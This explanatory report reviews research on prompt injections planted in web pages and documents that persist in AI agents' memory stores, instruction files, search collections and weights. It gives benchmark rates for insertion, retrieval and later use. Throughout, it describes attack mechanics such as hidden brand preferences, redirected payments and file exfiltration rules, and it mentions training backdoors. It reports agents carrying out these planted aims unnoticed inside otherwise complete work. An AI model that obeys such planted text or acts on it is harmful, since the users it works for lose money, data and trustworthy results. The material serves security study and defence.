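# Whether AI agents that learn from the web retain planted instructions permanently

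## How something read on the web can outlast the session

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a web browser, a file system or a command line. People use agents to compare products, answer email and write software, and much of that work means reading text that strangers wrote. Some of that text contains instructions aimed at the agent. These instructions can change what the agent does while the page is open. They can also have an effect weeks later if the agent copied them into its notes, or if a developer collected the page as training material for a new model.

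The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists memory among an agent's ordinary tools, along with web browsers and a computer interface. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes the AI model, which predicts and generates, from the AI system, which combines one or more models with other components. Text can persist in either. A note about a user is stored in the system, in a file or database that people can open and read. What a model learned in training is stored in its weights, the numbers that determine its output, which people can't read as text.

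### Why an ordinary injection ends with the session

A session is one bounded run of an agent, such as a single conversation or job. During a session, the model works from its context, which is the text available to it when it produces its next output. The context contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the pages and files the agent has opened, and the model's earlier replies. A new session starts with a fresh context, apart from whatever the software loads from storage, as Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes. Information from one session can therefore influence a later one only if it leaves a persistent side effect, as *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) states in its formal model.

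Indirect prompt injection means hiding instructions in content that an agent reads, so that the agent may obey them as if its user had given them. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) first stated the problem. Earlier work had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing. The paper showed that a third party could steer a model through a web page, an email or a document, because the model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. The researchers demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot and their own mock applications built around GPT-4.

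A page of kettle reviews might contain a line telling AI shopping assistants that the reader prefers an invented brand called Alder. An assistant that reads the page may put Alder at the top of its answer and keep favouring it for the rest of the chat. In most of the demonstrations by Greshake and colleagues, the model retained the injection throughout the conversation. But when the user starts a new chat, the line is no longer in the context, and the assistant has no trace of it. If the assistant visits the page again, it is exposed a second time, and the effect again ends with the chat. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) notes that an ordinary injection has to be in the active context every time, while an attack on memory needs only one successful write.

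In their 2023 paper, Greshake and colleagues gave a mock chat application a simple store for notes and exposed it to an injection that made it save part of the attack there. After they reset the agent, it behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from its notes. Reading them compromised the agent again, and it answered in a pirate accent, as the planted text directed. The demonstration used prepared content and a user who asked for the notes, so it showed that the mechanism works, but not how often it would work in ordinary use.

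### Where the text can survive

Text can affect an agent later only if it is saved outside the context and some process brings it back. Xie and colleagues distinguish storage that the system loads by default from storage it consults only under some condition, such as a successful search or the opening of a file. In their experiments, text always reached the later context from the first kind of storage and did so about half the time from the second. So a planted line's chance of reaching a later context depends a good deal on where it is saved, even if the wording is identical.

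| Place | Who writes to it | When the agent reads it | What erases it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory store | The agent, on request or on its own judgment | Every session, or when a search finds a match | Deleting or overwriting the entry and any copies |
| Instruction file | Users and developers, sometimes the agent | Usually at the start of every session | Editing the file |
| Skill (a saved procedure for a type of task) | People, and some agents after finishing a task | When a task seems to call for it | Editing or removing the skill |
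| Search collection | Whoever maintains it, often through automatic collection | When a query matches | Removing the document and its index entries |
| Cache | Software, automatically | When someone repeats a request or makes a similar one | Expiry or clearing |
| Model weights | The developer, through training | For every output | No direct deletion; further training or a replacement model |

A memory store is a database or set of notes that an agent keeps between sessions. Dash and colleagues divide writes to memory into direct ones, where an explicit instruction determines what the agent saves, and inferred ones, where the model decides what is worth saving. The Alder line could be saved either way. The assistant might take it for a request to remember something, or it might decide that a shopper's favourite brand is worth saving.

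Products differ in how often they read such entries back. Dash and colleagues tested two agent systems, HERMES and OpenClaw. HERMES adds its stored memory to the model's standing instructions when a session begins, while OpenClaw reads memory only if the agent calls a search tool. A note about Alder would therefore be in HERMES's instructions even when the user was asking about train times.

OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that deleting a chat may not delete a separate memory saved from it. To remove the information, the user has to delete both, along with any other source that contains it, such as an uploaded file or a connected email account. Saved memories last until the user deletes them, but the details ChatGPT draws from past chats can change as the system revises what it treats as useful. A preference for Alder might therefore stay indefinitely if it was saved as a memory,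 but drop out after a while if it was only a detail from an old chat.

Instruction files are meant to be written by people. In Claude Code they hold a project's conventions and commands, and the main ones load in full at the start of every session. Claude Code also has automatic memory, in which the agent writes notes for itself based on corrections and preferences it encounters while working. Anthropic says that the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index to those notes, whichever is less, load at the start of each conversation, and that the agent opens the more detailed files as needed. Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a set period, but the notes stay until the user or the agent edits or deletes them.

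An Alder rule in a project's main instruction file would thus enter every session on that project, while one in a skill for ordering office supplies would surface only when the agent ordered them. Gadgil and Sunku (2026), in *Bad Memory*, found it difficult to use untrusted outside content to make coding agents overwrite their own memory files, though text already in those files could affect both current and future sessions.

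Search collections and caches keep copies for different reasons. A search collection is a set of documents indexed so that an agent can fetch the passages that fit a query. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could reach even a model without web access by tampering with the documents it retrieves. If a retailer's collection includes the kettle page, its assistant can find the Alder line long after the original has gone offline, and will do so for every customer whose question matches. A cache stores a page or a finished answer to avoid fetching or generating it again. The assistant might read the kettle page once and recommend Alder, and the software could then give that stored answer to other people who ask about kettles without the model seeing the planted line again.

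The last place is the model's weights, which developers change by training and agents do not ordinarily change by browsing. Pretraining is the first training of a model on a very large body of text, much of it from the web. Post-training covers the later stages that turn the result into an assistant or an agent. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Developers do it as part of post-training, and customers may do it afterwards to adapt a model to their own work. According to the survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026), pretraining builds broad knowledge, and fine-tuning shapes how the model draws on that knowledge and acts on it.

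A crawler, a program that collects web pages in bulk, might pick up the kettle page before it disappears, and the Alder line would then be one among a vast number of lines in the training data. Training on it would adjust the model's weights slightly towards predicting similar text, rather than store the line as a separate entry. Whether that adjustment ever affects a recommendation depends on how much similar text there is and on what training follows.

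Stored memories could also reach a model's weights through training. For personal accounts, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information to improve its models if the user has left the relevant setting on. By default, it does not train on content from business, enterprise or education workspaces. This policy permits training on memories but does not establish that any particular memory was ever used. Still, deleting a planted entry from the store may not prevent every later use of its contents.

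### What "permanent" means

Schneier (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants*, quotes a study of Google's Gemini assistants that lists "Short-term Context Poisoning" and "Permanent Memory Poisoning" as separate threats. This report calls an influence permanent if it continues without the original page or further action by the attacker, even if it may eventually fade or be removed by deletion or later training.

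In an example from *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an agent reads an imported note with an instruction to name a company called Harbor Clearing in future expense summaries, and keeps this as a default rule. Someone then removes the note. When the user asks for a routine summary in a new session, the agent still names Harbor Clearing, although the expense record lists Northstar Travel as the recipient. The summary is otherwise complete, so the user has little reason to look for an error.

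The condition about the attacker excludes some long-running compromises. Greshake and colleagues also built a demonstration in which a compromised agent fetched new commands from the attacker's server at each request. This could continue for months, but it would stop if the server shut down. A page that an agent rereads every morning is also repeated exposure, because it depends on the attacker keeping the page online.

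A planted instruction can also keep influencing an assistant after the entry that first carried it is gone. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) uses "persistence" for the later retrieval of an original planted entry and "propagation" for its spread into new or rewritten ones. An assistant that acts on the Alder preference may then record that it bought the user an Alder kettle, and that record can influence the next purchase even if the user has deleted the first note. *MemoryDojo* also counts a rewritten entry as planted content if it preserves the instruction's meaning, and even a fragment that preserves part of it.

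Fading is the least visible of the three endings because no one has to decide on it. A summary may leave the preference out, or newer entries may rank above it in a search. In Claude Code, a line can end up past the point where the index stops loading, but the text is still on disk and the agent could come across it again.

A planted memory can be a false fact or an instruction. An assistant that accepts the false claim "Alder kettles have the longest warranty" can reason correctly, follow the user's wishes and still buy the wrong kettle. An instruction to prefer Alder, by contrast, has to compete with what the user asked for. In tests that included online shopping, Xie and colleagues found that planted facts changed later behaviour far more often than planted preferences did. They think this is because a preference has to override the criteria the agent already has. A false fact is also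 harder to screen out on arrival, because it need not contain anything that looks like a command.

The source of the instruction also matters. If the user had said that she likes Alder, storing the preference and acting on it would be good service. Wang and colleagues therefore separately assess whether the source had the authority to set a rule, whether the agent retained the rule, and whether it adopted the rule in a later decision. An agent can retain an unauthorised rule without ever acting on it.

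A backdoor is behaviour that a model learned in training and that appears only when a particular cue, the trigger, is present. A stored instruction can also be conditional, for example by applying only to kettles, but it is text that the agent has to load before it can have any effect, and a person with access can read and delete it. A backdoored model needs no stored note. It might recommend kettles impartially in every test and favour Alder only when a request contains some unrelated phrase, and clearing its memory would make no difference. Not everything planted in training is a backdoor, since a model that had absorbed the false warranty claim would repeat it without any cue. Backdoors attract particular concern because ordinary testing can miss them and later training may not remove them, as Anthropic researchers reported in the 2024 Sleeper Agents study of models they had deliberately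 backdoored.

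## From a web page to a stored memory to a later action

Text planted on a web page affects a later action only if three stages succeed. The assistant must save the text to memory (insertion), load it in a later session (retrieval), and act differently because of it (use). A stored entry that derives from an attacker's text is called a planted memory. An assistant may save a claim about Alder kettles but never load it because the user never asks about kettles again, or it may load the claim and ignore it.

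### How an entry gets written

Some assistants have a memory tool, a function the model can call during a conversation with the text to save. The model that reads a web page therefore also decides whether to save anything from it. Other assistants use a memory manager, a separate program that reviews the exchange after the model has replied and extracts what seems worth keeping.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested both designs. Its manager was a second language model with instructions adapted from Mem0, a popular open-source memory system. The manager received the user's question and the model's reply, but not the document the model had read, so a planted line could reach the store only if the model repeated its content in the reply.

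Dash and colleagues distinguish four write channels, according to what sets off the write and what determines the saved text:

- Text in the context explicitly tells the agent to save something, and the agent saves what it was told to.
- The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) tells the agent to keep relevant information. Anything the agent reads can then set off a write, and the model judges what qualifies.
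- When the context fills up or the session ends, the agent condenses the history into stored notes. This is called compaction, and the model's summary determines what survives.
- After finishing a task, the agent writes up the steps it took as a skill for similar tasks.

Planted text has to look like a command only when it enters memory through an explicit instruction. Through the other channels, the model saves text that it considers relevant, important or part of a procedure that worked. Dash and colleagues also point out that agents typically have no check between deciding to save something and saving it, and that compaction prompts seldom include an instruction to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones.

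### Three rates and their product

Suppose that an attacker makes N attempts. The assistant stores the planted entry in I of them, loads it later in R of those, and acts on it in U of those. The share of attempts that succeed from end to end is U/N, which is the product of three rates:

U/N = I/N × R/I × U/R

I/N is the insertion rate, R/I the retrieval rate and U/R the use rate. The equation is exact if all three rates come from the same attempts and each is calculated only over the cases that passed the previous stage. Published rates often have different denominators, so a high rate at one stage may be weak evidence of how often the whole chain succeeds.

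### Agents that save and load more freely

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 test cases covering six kinds of attack and seven types of work, including email, web browsing and running code. They ran it on HERMES and OpenClaw, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B. After each task, they checked whether the memory store contained the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. They then gave the agent a related request in a new session and checked whether its response reflected the instruction. They call this second measure a retrieval success rate, but it covers both retrieval and use, because it counts cases where a stored instruction changed the agent's behaviour.

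On average across the kinds of attack, HERMES stored the planted instruction in 66.67% of cases and later acted on it in 64.70% of those. OpenClaw stored it in 34.25% of cases and acted on it in 17.40% of those. Multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and averaging the products gives the share of cases in which the agent both stored the instruction and acted on it, which is about 43% for HERMES and 5% for OpenClaw.

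Both agents use the same model, so the difference has to come from the surrounding software. HERMES has a more permissive retention policy, and it starts compaction at 2,200 characters of memory, a threshold that planted text can easily help it reach. It also loads memory automatically, which makes it more likely to act on what it has stored. The retention policy mattered most for false statements that contained no command; HERMES stored 64.50% of these and OpenClaw 8.33%.

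A higher insertion rate did not always lead to more successful attacks. On OpenClaw, instructions conditional on a later user reply got into memory in 67.89% of cases, compared with 18.25% for plain commands. But the agent acted on only 13.79% of the stored conditional instructions, compared with 44.23% of the stored commands, so both kinds of attack succeeded about equally often overall, at 9% and 8%.

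Dash and colleagues conclude that the features that help an agent with long-running work, such as saving a lot and loading it automatically, also make it easier to poison. Their evidence comes from one model. For email, Slack and web browsing, they placed the attacker's text directly in the context, labelled as untrusted external data, instead of having the agent fetch it. The rates may differ when an agent finds the page itself.

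### What six models stored

Earlier research often gave the attacker more access than someone who only writes a web page would have. AgentPoison, from 2024, put malicious records directly into the memory or search collection. MINJA, a 2025 attack by Dong and colleagues, needed no direct access because it induced the agent to write the records itself, but the attacker had to send the agent queries over several turns. Pulipaka and colleagues gave the attacker control of a single document that the user brings to the assistant. The attacker could not see the system prompt or the memory store, and took no part in any conversation.

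The researchers assembled 700 test cases, each pairing a document with an attacker's goal. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, program code, emails, court decisions and web pages, and in each case the user asked an ordinary question about the document. In 500 cases, the goal was to influence the assistant's conversation by planting a memory that falsely attributed a brand preference, political belief or personal detail to the user. In the other 200, the goal was to influence an agent's actions, such as making it leave a clause out of contracts or send files to an outside address. An automated search had produced one reusable attack text, which the researchers combined with each goal. An insertion counted as successful only if another language model judged that the saved entry kept the attacker's meaning.

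| Model | Conversation goals, model writes memory | Conversation goals, manager writes memory | Action goals, model writes memory | Action goals, manager writes memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
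| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |

These rates are for a carefully prepared attack. When the researchers tried a simpler attack from earlier work, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 stored less than 5% of the conversation goals through their memory tools, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored none. Gemini, Kimi and DeepSeek still stored between 62% and 79%. With a memory manager, the simpler attack almost never worked on any model.

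A manager lowered insertion in every row because the model had to carry the planted content into its reply and the manager then had to extract it. How much protection this gives depends on the manager. The researchers passed the same conversations, from a sample of 70 documents, to five managers. Averaged over the six assistants, insertion ranged from 24.3% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 63.8% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the manager used in the main experiment. The cautious managers often wrote nothing in doubtful cases.

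Using documents in 20 languages other than English had little effect on whether planted instructions entered memory, though the attack text remained in English. Harmless memories already in the store also made little difference in most settings.

When Claude saved nothing, it often told the user about the attempt and declined, doing so in 41.9% of such cases for conversation goals and 61.2% for action goals. The other models mostly answered the question without mentioning the attempt. When Claude did save the planted entry, its reply typically began by saying it had saved a memory, so an attentive user could notice.

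In a separate analysis of smaller open-weight models, the researchers measured attention, roughly how heavily a model draws on each part of its context. The models generally paid more attention to the planted text when an insertion succeeded. But in 125 cases, GPT-OSS-20B attended to the text but saved nothing, so attention alone was not enough. The researchers think a model also has to mistake the text for a legitimate user request.

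The researchers ran most of these tests in their own reconstruction of the commercial assistants. To check the reconstruction, they took 25 attacks per model that had worked there and tried them on the live websites. The target memory appeared in 24 of 25 cases each for ChatGPT 5.4 with extended thinking and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 22 for Kimi K2.6 and 16 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In several runs, Gemini responded that it could not form memories, or that it had saved one when none was visible.

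These checks support the reconstruction, but they do not measure insertion rates for the live products, because they left out attacks that had failed in the test system. Claude's 24 of 25 is therefore compatible with its much lower rates in the table. The checks also tested only insertion, not whether the live products later acted on the memories.

### What the models loaded and acted on

For the later stages, Pulipaka and colleagues sampled 400 goals, half about conversation and half about actions. They removed the document, put the planted memory among harmless ones and started a new session. They tested each conversation goal in a chat of three to six turns and each action goal in a task in a simulated OpenClaw workspace. Half of the later requests were related to the planted memory. A second memory manager, running on GPT-OSS-20B, selected the memories that seemed useful for the request.

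When the request was related to the planted memory, this manager selected that memory in 90% to 95% of conversation cases and 94% to 98% of action cases. When the request was unrelated, the rates fell to 3% to 8% for conversation and 13% to 18% for action. Such a manager would usually load a note about Alder for a question about kettles and leave it out for one about train times. The researchers had also reworded planted entries to resemble likely requests where this didn't change the meaning, which should make retrieval more likely.

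Embedding search, a more mechanical method, produced a different pattern. It represents each text as a list of numbers and returns a fixed number of stored entries whose numbers are closest to those of the request, however poor the match. The researchers used it on stores of 40 to 60 memories. With unrelated requests, it loaded planted conversation memories 34% to 44% of the time when it returned 15 entries, and 3% to 6% of the time when it returned five. But it loaded planted action memories at least 98% of the time in both settings, which the researchers attribute to the resemblance between operational instructions and agent tasks in general.

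The use rate is the share of sessions in which the memory affected the model's behaviour once it was in the context. On related requests, it was 60% to 89% for actions and 42% to 85% for conversation goals. On unrelated requests, it fell to between 6% and 17% for actions and between 0% and 6% for conversation goals. The introduction to *Hidden in Memory* calls the 60% to 89% range a retrieval rate, but the abstract and results show that it is the rate of use after retrieval.

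| Model | Conversation: retrieval | Conversation: use | Conversation: end to end | Actions: retrieval | Actions: use | Actions: end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 42% | 41.0% | 98% | 83% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92% | 54% | 58.0% | 96% | 79% | 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% | 69% | 52.0% | 94% | 60% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 83% | 73.9% | 95% | 89% | 60.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91% | 78% | 69.0% | 95% | 82% | 66.0% |
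| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 95% | 85% | not reported | 95% | 80% | not reported |

The table covers only related requests. The end-to-end columns come from a separate analysis that follows the same cases through all three stages and counts a failed insertion as a failed attack. For unrelated requests, the end-to-end rates were at most 1% for conversation and 5% for actions.

Claude's results show why the stages should be measured separately. Its 3% success rate for action attacks is almost entirely due to resistance at insertion. When the researchers put an action memory into the store themselves, Claude carried out or attempted the action in 60% of related tasks. In the coupled analysis, only three of Claude's 100 related action cases got past insertion, and the attack succeeded in all three.

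According to the researchers, models most often used planted memories that looked like ordinary background about the user. For example, they treated a false health condition as a constraint on the answer. Across the six models, invented personal details affected 40.0% of conversations and brand promotion affected 41.5%, counting related and unrelated requests together. Xie and colleagues had found planted facts far more effective than planted preferences. The results may differ because even preferences in this study were stated as facts about the user.

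Action goals to steal data were among the hardest to insert into memory, but once there, they had the highest use rate in every model. The models may have detected the danger more easily in a stranger's document than in what appeared to be the user's own notes.

### A worked example

The separately measured rates for GPT-5.5, on conversation goals with related requests, are 99.8% for insertion through the memory tool, 92.0% for retrieval and 54.0% for use:

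0.998 × 0.920 × 0.540 = 0.496

Multiplying the rates for each stage gives a predicted success rate of 49.6%. In their coupled analysis, Pulipaka and colleagues found a rate of 58.0%. GPT-5.5 stored the memory in all 100 attempts, the manager retrieved it in 95, and it affected the later conversation in 58.

Most of the 8.4-percentage-point gap comes from the use rate. The 54.0% use rate covers all 100 test conversations, with the planted memory placed in the context whether or not a manager would have selected it. The coupled rate of 61.1% (58 of 95) covers only conversations for which the manager did select it. A model is probably more likely to use memories that a manager selects as relevant, so the stages are not independent.

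But selection cannot explain the whole gap. If the manager had only removed five of the 100 memories, at most 54 conversations could still have shown an effect, so the other four successes must come from differences between the runs. A manager also leaves out many harmless memories, which could make the planted one more prominent. Chance is another possibility, since the 95% confidence interval for the 54.0% extends ten points in either direction.

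The result also depends on what counts as using the memory. The 54 conversations include every case in which the judging model detected any influence from the planted memory. In 37 of them, the memory shaped the substance of the reply. Counting only those cases (37%) lowers the product from 49.6% to about 34%.

Results from the main experiment and the coupled analysis are less comparable for actions. GPT-5.4 stored 97.0% of action goals in the main experiment but only about 80% in the coupled analysis, so multiplying the main experiment's rates would overstate its end-to-end result for actions. The same calculation understates GPT-5.5's end-to-end result for conversation.

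Later-task reach is the share of all later tasks in which the agent carries out the attacker's aim. It depends on how often the user brings a related task, so the end-to-end rate on related requests is not enough to determine it. For GPT-5.4 and action goals, the coupled rates were 63% on related tasks and 3% on unrelated ones when a manager chose the memories, and 68% and 11% when the software loaded every memory into the context. If one task in twenty is related, the average reach is about 6% with the manager and 14% without it. Most of the difference comes from unrelated tasks, where the manager usually keeps the planted memory out.

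### Changing the software around the model

Pulipaka and colleagues also tested whether insertion depends on the model or on the product built around it. They reconstructed the setups of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, partly from leaked system prompts, and ran three models in each. Each setup included the system prompt, the memory tool, the place where stored memories appear and the format of uploaded documents. The rates below are for 100 cases, half with conversation goals and half with action goals.

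| Model | ChatGPT-style setup | Claude-style setup | Gemini-style setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 46% | 80% |

GPT-5.5 went from storing nearly every planted memory to storing almost none, with no change to its weights. Claude's insertion rate was more than twice as high in the ChatGPT-style setup as in its own. A result for either model therefore applies to that model inside a particular product, and a new system prompt or document format could quickly change the result.

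The choice of model still made some difference. In the ChatGPT-style setup, Claude stored 98% of the conversation goals but only 56% of the action goals, while GPT-5.5 stored 94% of the action goals and Gemini stored all of them. The researchers suggest that Claude's safety training may explain why it stored fewer action goals.

The swap changed the whole setup at once, so it does not show which part was responsible. The Claude-style prompt warns that stored memories may be malicious, while the ChatGPT-style prompt does not. One prompt also puts labelled tags around document text, and the other uses no visible wrapper. Such differences might also help explain why Gadgil and Sunku found it difficult to make coding agents overwrite their memory files.

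### Wrong decisions in finished work

A user may overlook a planted memory if the agent otherwise does the job properly. Wang and colleagues designed MemHarmBench, the source of the Harbor Clearing example, to measure this. It combines 24 attack templates with 12 work settings to make 288 cases. In 192 cases the rule is hidden in external content, and in the other 96 it arrives as an instruction from a collaborator with little authority. In every case, the attacker wants the agent to make a specific choice that evaluators can check, such as a payment recipient, a software setting or the product at the top of a ranking.

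The agent first encounters the rule in one session. If it retains the rule, it then receives a legitimate task in a new session, without the original content or any mention of the attacker's choice. Wang and colleagues ran every case three times on OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with two 2025 models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The results for rules hidden in external content were as follows:

| Agent and model | Retained the rule | Adopted it later, if retained | Retained and adopted, of all attempts |
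|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5 | 83.3% | 75.0% | 62.5% |
| OpenClaw, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.0% | 76.4% | 57.3% |
| Claude Code, GPT-5 | 91.7% | 62.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Code, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.3% | 59.4% | 49.5% |

The retention rates are high partly because the user asked the agent to adopt a workflow convention in the first task, and because an agent that did not retain the rule could receive one follow-up in the same session. The figures therefore describe what happens when a user asks an agent to adopt conventions from a file that an attacker has altered. They do not show how often agents retain such rules while browsing.

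Among cases in which the agent had retained the rule, an average of 55.71% across the four combinations ended with the agent adopting the attacker's choice, completing the later task and showing no anomaly such as looping or contradicting itself. For plans to change software settings, the rate was 83.42%. Some of those plans included validation and approval steps alongside the unauthorised setting, so checking that the work was complete would not have revealed the problem.

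In the main study, Claude Code kept other files besides its memory between sessions, and these may have contributed to its results. Wang and colleagues therefore ran smaller tests that carried over only the agent's own memory. With GPT-5 in OpenClaw, the agent adopted the attacker's preferred option in 20% of all cases, and in 45% when that option was made more relevant to the user's request. When the later task was an unrelated summary, the rate was 5%. This agrees with the effect of related requests in *Hidden in Memory*.

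Another test put unrelated work sessions between planting and the later task. After four such sessions, Claude Code's adoption rate fell from 35% to 30% with GPT-5 and from 25% to 20% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some rules had no immediate effect but influenced the later task, so a single clean result soon after exposure would not have ruled out a planted memory.

The last test used a newer model, Claude Haiku 5.5, in Claude Code, and put the attacker's instruction in an image on a web page. The agent retained the rule in 52.5% of 240 cases and later ranked the attacker's product first in 40.0%. It ranked the product first in 42.5% of cases when the same words appeared as text, and in 2.5% when the image was clean, which is a rough baseline for how often it would have done so anyway. In six of the 96 cases where the agent ranked the product first after seeing the injected image, the evaluators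 had found no retained rule. Wang and colleagues suggest that the retention check may have missed some influence, or that the influence reached the later session by another route.

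## How long a planted memory lasts

The MemHarmBench tests put four unrelated sessions between planting and the later task, which is a short interval for an assistant in daily use. Yang and colleagues followed planted text for much longer in MemoryDojo, where an agent can work through up to 59 more tasks after a single exposure. They tested five memory systems, so the results also show how much memory design matters.

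MemoryDojo has 155 sequences of tasks, such as turning an email into a calendar event, changing a standing order or comparing rental cars. Each task is one session, and the software loads whatever the memory system finds for the request. In 93 sequences, all the tasks come from one of four domains: office work, travel, banking or the messaging service Slack. Another 31 sequences mix the four domains and last between 5 and 60 sessions. The remaining 31 repeat the mixed sequences with a memory that already holds a user's earlier conversations, which average about 48 sessions and 500 messages.

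In each run, the attacker's text appears once, at the end of a tool's output and normally in the first session, and the attacker does nothing after that. The attacker wants the agent to send $10 to a particular account in the banking domain and to recommend a particular hotel in the travel domain. When a session ends, the software passes the memory system a record of the request, the agent's messages and actions, the tool outputs and the final answer. This record leaves out the memories the agent had loaded, so loading an old entry does not by itself create a new copy.

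### What MemoryDojo counts

Suppose there are N runs, with L tasks in total after the planting sessions. The benchmark has four main measures:

- Insertion rate = I/N, where I is the number of runs in which the memory holds planted content at the end of the planting session.
- Retrieval rate = R/L, where R is the number of later tasks for which the system loads planted content.
- Later-task reach = U/L, where U is the number of later tasks in which the agent carries out the attacker's aim.
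- Share of runs reached = B/N, where B is the number of runs with at least one such task.

R and U count tasks here, rather than attempts as in the three-stage chain. L includes the later tasks of runs in which insertion failed. Later-task reach is the retrieval rate multiplied by U/R, the share of retrievals the agent acts on.

### Why the five systems differ

The first results are for ordinary planted texts, sequences within one domain and the model GPT-5.6-Luna:

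| Memory system | Insertion rate | Retrieval rate | Acted on, of retrievals | Later-task reach | Runs reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% | 38.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% | 24.7% |

Four of the five systems stored the planted text almost every time, and with those four the agent acted on the text about a quarter of the times it was retrieved. Most of the difference between these four systems therefore comes from how often they retrieved the text.

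*A-MEM* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory system that saves each interaction as a note containing the original content, keywords, tags and a description written by a model. A search returns the notes closest to the request, along with notes linked to them. If an interaction included both a calendar task and a planted instruction, a later question about the calendar can bring back the note with the instruction still in it.

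Memora produces a similar result in a different way. It extracts short facts but also keeps the sessions they came from, and in MemoryDojo's configuration it can load those sessions along with the facts. Yang and colleagues traced one search in which Memora reached the session containing the planted text by following a link from a harmless fact, although that session was not among the direct results.

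Graphiti also keeps the raw text, but its search does not return that text. *Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) explains that Graphiti extracts people, things and the relations between them, and answers searches with those facts and with summaries. MemoryDojo used only the relation facts. In a banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, the store held the planted text word for word, but the facts it returned did not include the instruction. Graphiti also marks an old fact as invalid when a newer one contradicts it. This could eventually invalidate a false claim about Alder kettles, but only if someone supplied a correction.

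Mem0 filters earlier, which probably explains its lower insertion rate. An instruction that its memory manager does not classify as a fact worth keeping never enters the store. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes how the manager compares the facts it extracts with similar entries, then adds, updates or deletes an entry, or changes nothing. MemoryDojo's configuration only adds facts.

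Letta loads one part of its memory, the core memory, into every session whatever the user asks. It searches the other parts for entries that match the request. A planted instruction that gets into core memory is therefore loaded even when it doesn't match the request.

The table compares complete products, not storage designs alone. For example, Mem0 could return 20 results per request and A-MEM only five, and changing these limits might change the order of the table.

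### Strengthened texts

Yang and colleagues also tested strengthened texts tailored to each memory system. The results give an upper estimate of what a capable attacker might achieve. Later-task reach rose to 46.3% with Letta, 44.0% with A-MEM, 29.8% with Memora, 21.0% with Mem0 and 9.3% with Graphiti. The share of runs reached ranged from 30.1% with Graphiti to 71.0% with A-MEM.

With Letta and A-MEM, the main change was that the agent acted more often on what it had loaded. For Letta, this share rose from 23.6% to 64.1%. Mem0 also stored the strengthened texts more often, in 77.4% of runs. The increase was smallest for Graphiti because its search still returned planted content for only 30.6% of later tasks.

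With strengthened texts, the agent carried out the attacker's aim more often in later tasks than in planting sessions for all five memory systems. In A-MEM, it did so in 44.0% of later tasks and 19.4% of planting sessions. With ordinary texts, the agent carried out the aim in 21% to 25% of planting sessions and less often in later tasks for every system.

Three other models received the same strengthened texts, and how often planted content was retrieved was a poor predictor of how often the agent acted on it. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta loaded planted content for every later task, but the agent acted on it in only 15.1%. With GPT-5.4-mini, Graphiti loaded it for 38.1% of tasks, and the agent acted on it in 0.3%. GPT-5.4-mini with Memora had the highest later-task reach in the comparison, at 48.7%.

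### After thirty sessions and more

In the mixed-domain sequences, which are long enough to show change over time, Yang and colleagues grouped the later tasks by their distance from the planting session. Later-task reach fell between the first ten tasks and those at distance 31 or more for A-MEM, Graphiti, Mem0 and Memora. Letta's reach stayed at about 15% throughout, and its retrieval rate stayed above 50%.

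Letta's core memory is the likely reason. In one run that Yang and colleagues traced, an instruction to send an email entered core memory in the first session, and the software was still loading it before session 20. In the other systems, each finished task adds material that competes with the planted entry in later searches. There is little evidence for the longest distances, though. Only six of the 31 mixed sequences have more than 31 sessions, and the researchers ran each of those six once per memory system for each of the four attack aims.

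A second benchmark supports this explanation. In *After the Attacker Leaves*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents whose software adds a memory file to the model's instructions at the start of every session. After planting an entry in the file, they ran five new sessions with the same ordinary request and found no steady decline in how often the agents acted on the entry. GPT-5.4 acted on it in 8.3% of the 36 test cases in each of the five sessions. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 30.6% of cases in the first session and 36.1% in the fifth. The model received practically the same input each time because the file and the request did not change. The test therefore covers only a memory that always loads and that nobody edits, and it doesn't show what happens when other notes accumulate.

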